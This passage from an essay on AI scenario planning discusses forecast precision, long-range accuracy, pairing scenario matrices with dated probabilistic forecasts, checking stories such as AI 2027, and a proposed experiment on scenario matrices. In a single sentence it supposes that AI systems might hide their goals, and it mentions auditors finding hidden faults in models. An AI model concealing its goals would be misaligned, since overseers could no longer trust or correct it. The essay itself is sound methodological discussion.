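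Some evidence also indicates that precise numbers contain useful information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) rounded 888,328 forecasts about world politics to the broad categories that phrases such as "likely" imply. The rounded forecasts were less accurate, which suggests that the forecasters knew more than the vaguer wording could express.

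However, AI scenarios usually concern events years away, and it isn't clear how far this skill extends. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, studied long-range forecasts of things that seldom change, such as national borders. The experts' accuracy depended on the topic, and it fell faster over time on topics where expertise hadn't helped with shorter forecasts either. AI in 2036 may be harder to forecast, since few people would call AI slow-moving.

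*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021), first published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020, proposes combining scenario planning with forecasting. Planners write scenarios, which help a government decide what to ask about, and forecasters estimate probabilities, which help it judge which way events are going.

For the invented government, this could mean turning each story into questions with clear answers and deadlines, such as whether fewer than five organisations will be able to train a frontier model by 2029, or whether independent auditors will find a serious hidden fault in a leading model before 2030. Forecasters would give probabilities and update them as news arrived, without having to estimate the chance of the whole Banyan story. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a method from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, similarly links the driving forces of a scenario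 exercise to forecasts. Its examples include a question about AI agents.

The probabilities may not need to be precise. Using the earlier scores for the four original worlds, and assuming the other three worlds are equally likely, backing a national leader has a higher expected score than licensing only if Sequoia is more than 50% likely. An official who thinks Sequoia has a 15% chance and a colleague who thinks it has a 40% chance should therefore both choose licensing. They would need to argue about the number only if one of them thought it was above 50%. This is probably the best answer to the worry about false precision, because it shows how rough a useful estimate can be.

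Some departments might still plan only for the most probable scenario. Listing the consequences of being unprepared next to each probability would help show that an unlikely scenario may still need preparation.

### What a date allows readers to check

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a single detailed story about the development of AI. It is both a scenario and a forecast, and it dates its events, sometimes to the month. After 2025 ended, readers could therefore compare its predictions for that year with what had happened.

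Such a comparison can show how far off a story's pace was, as well as whether the story was right. Suppose that in a story the best score on some AI test rises from 40% to 80% in a year, but the actual score rises only to 70%. Progress was three-quarters as fast as predicted. If that pace continued, an event the story had placed two years ahead would arrive after about two years and eight months. A reader could postpone the story's later events and keep the rest of it.

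However, a scenario's early accuracy is only weak evidence about its later chapters. It might be right about test scores in the first year and wrong about whether AI systems will hide their goals in the third, because these have different causes. People also tend to remember the successes. Admirers credit Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* with anticipating the rise of chatbots and of models that reason step by step. To know how impressive that is, one would need to count the AI scenarios from 2021 that got these things wrong.

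An undated matrix is much harder to check. If nobody has built superintelligence by 2035, Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds will still be as possible as they were in 2026. The World Economic Forum's four worlds are set in 2030, so readers can eventually see which came closest. But the four differ so much that one will probably look roughly right whatever happens, and the Forum gave no probabilities to check.

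A team can fix much of this by adding dates and probabilities to its signposts. The government might give a 70% chance that fewer than five organisations will be able to train a frontier model by 2029. One such forecast can't prove much, since events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. With twenty or thirty forecasts, the government could check whether the people who built its matrix understood the forces they put in it.

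### The missing experiment

No study appears to have directly tested whether a scenario matrix improves people's judgement about AI. The closest evidence is the freight study, in which experts considered technology they had worked with for years.

Such a test wouldn't be very difficult to run. Researchers could recruit a few hundred officials and give each one, at random, a two-by-two matrix about AI, a single dated story, a short course in probability, or an ordinary briefing with the same facts. Everyone would then forecast a list of AI developments over the next year and choose between several policies. The researchers could score the forecasts at the end of the year. They could also ask each official what might go wrong with the chosen policy, and check whether those given the matrix thought of problems the others missed. That might be a fairer test of the matrix than forecasting, since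 planners use it more to find weaknesses in their plans than to predict events.

The researchers would need matrices from more than one team. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* reports laboratory and field studies with managers, executives and postgraduate students. Showing participants real but one-sided views of the business world beforehand could dramatically change the scenarios they wrote. A team that met in the week of a serious AI accident might therefore build a very different matrix from a team that met a month earlier. If the experiment used only one team's work, the result might reflect when that team met rather than how well the method works.
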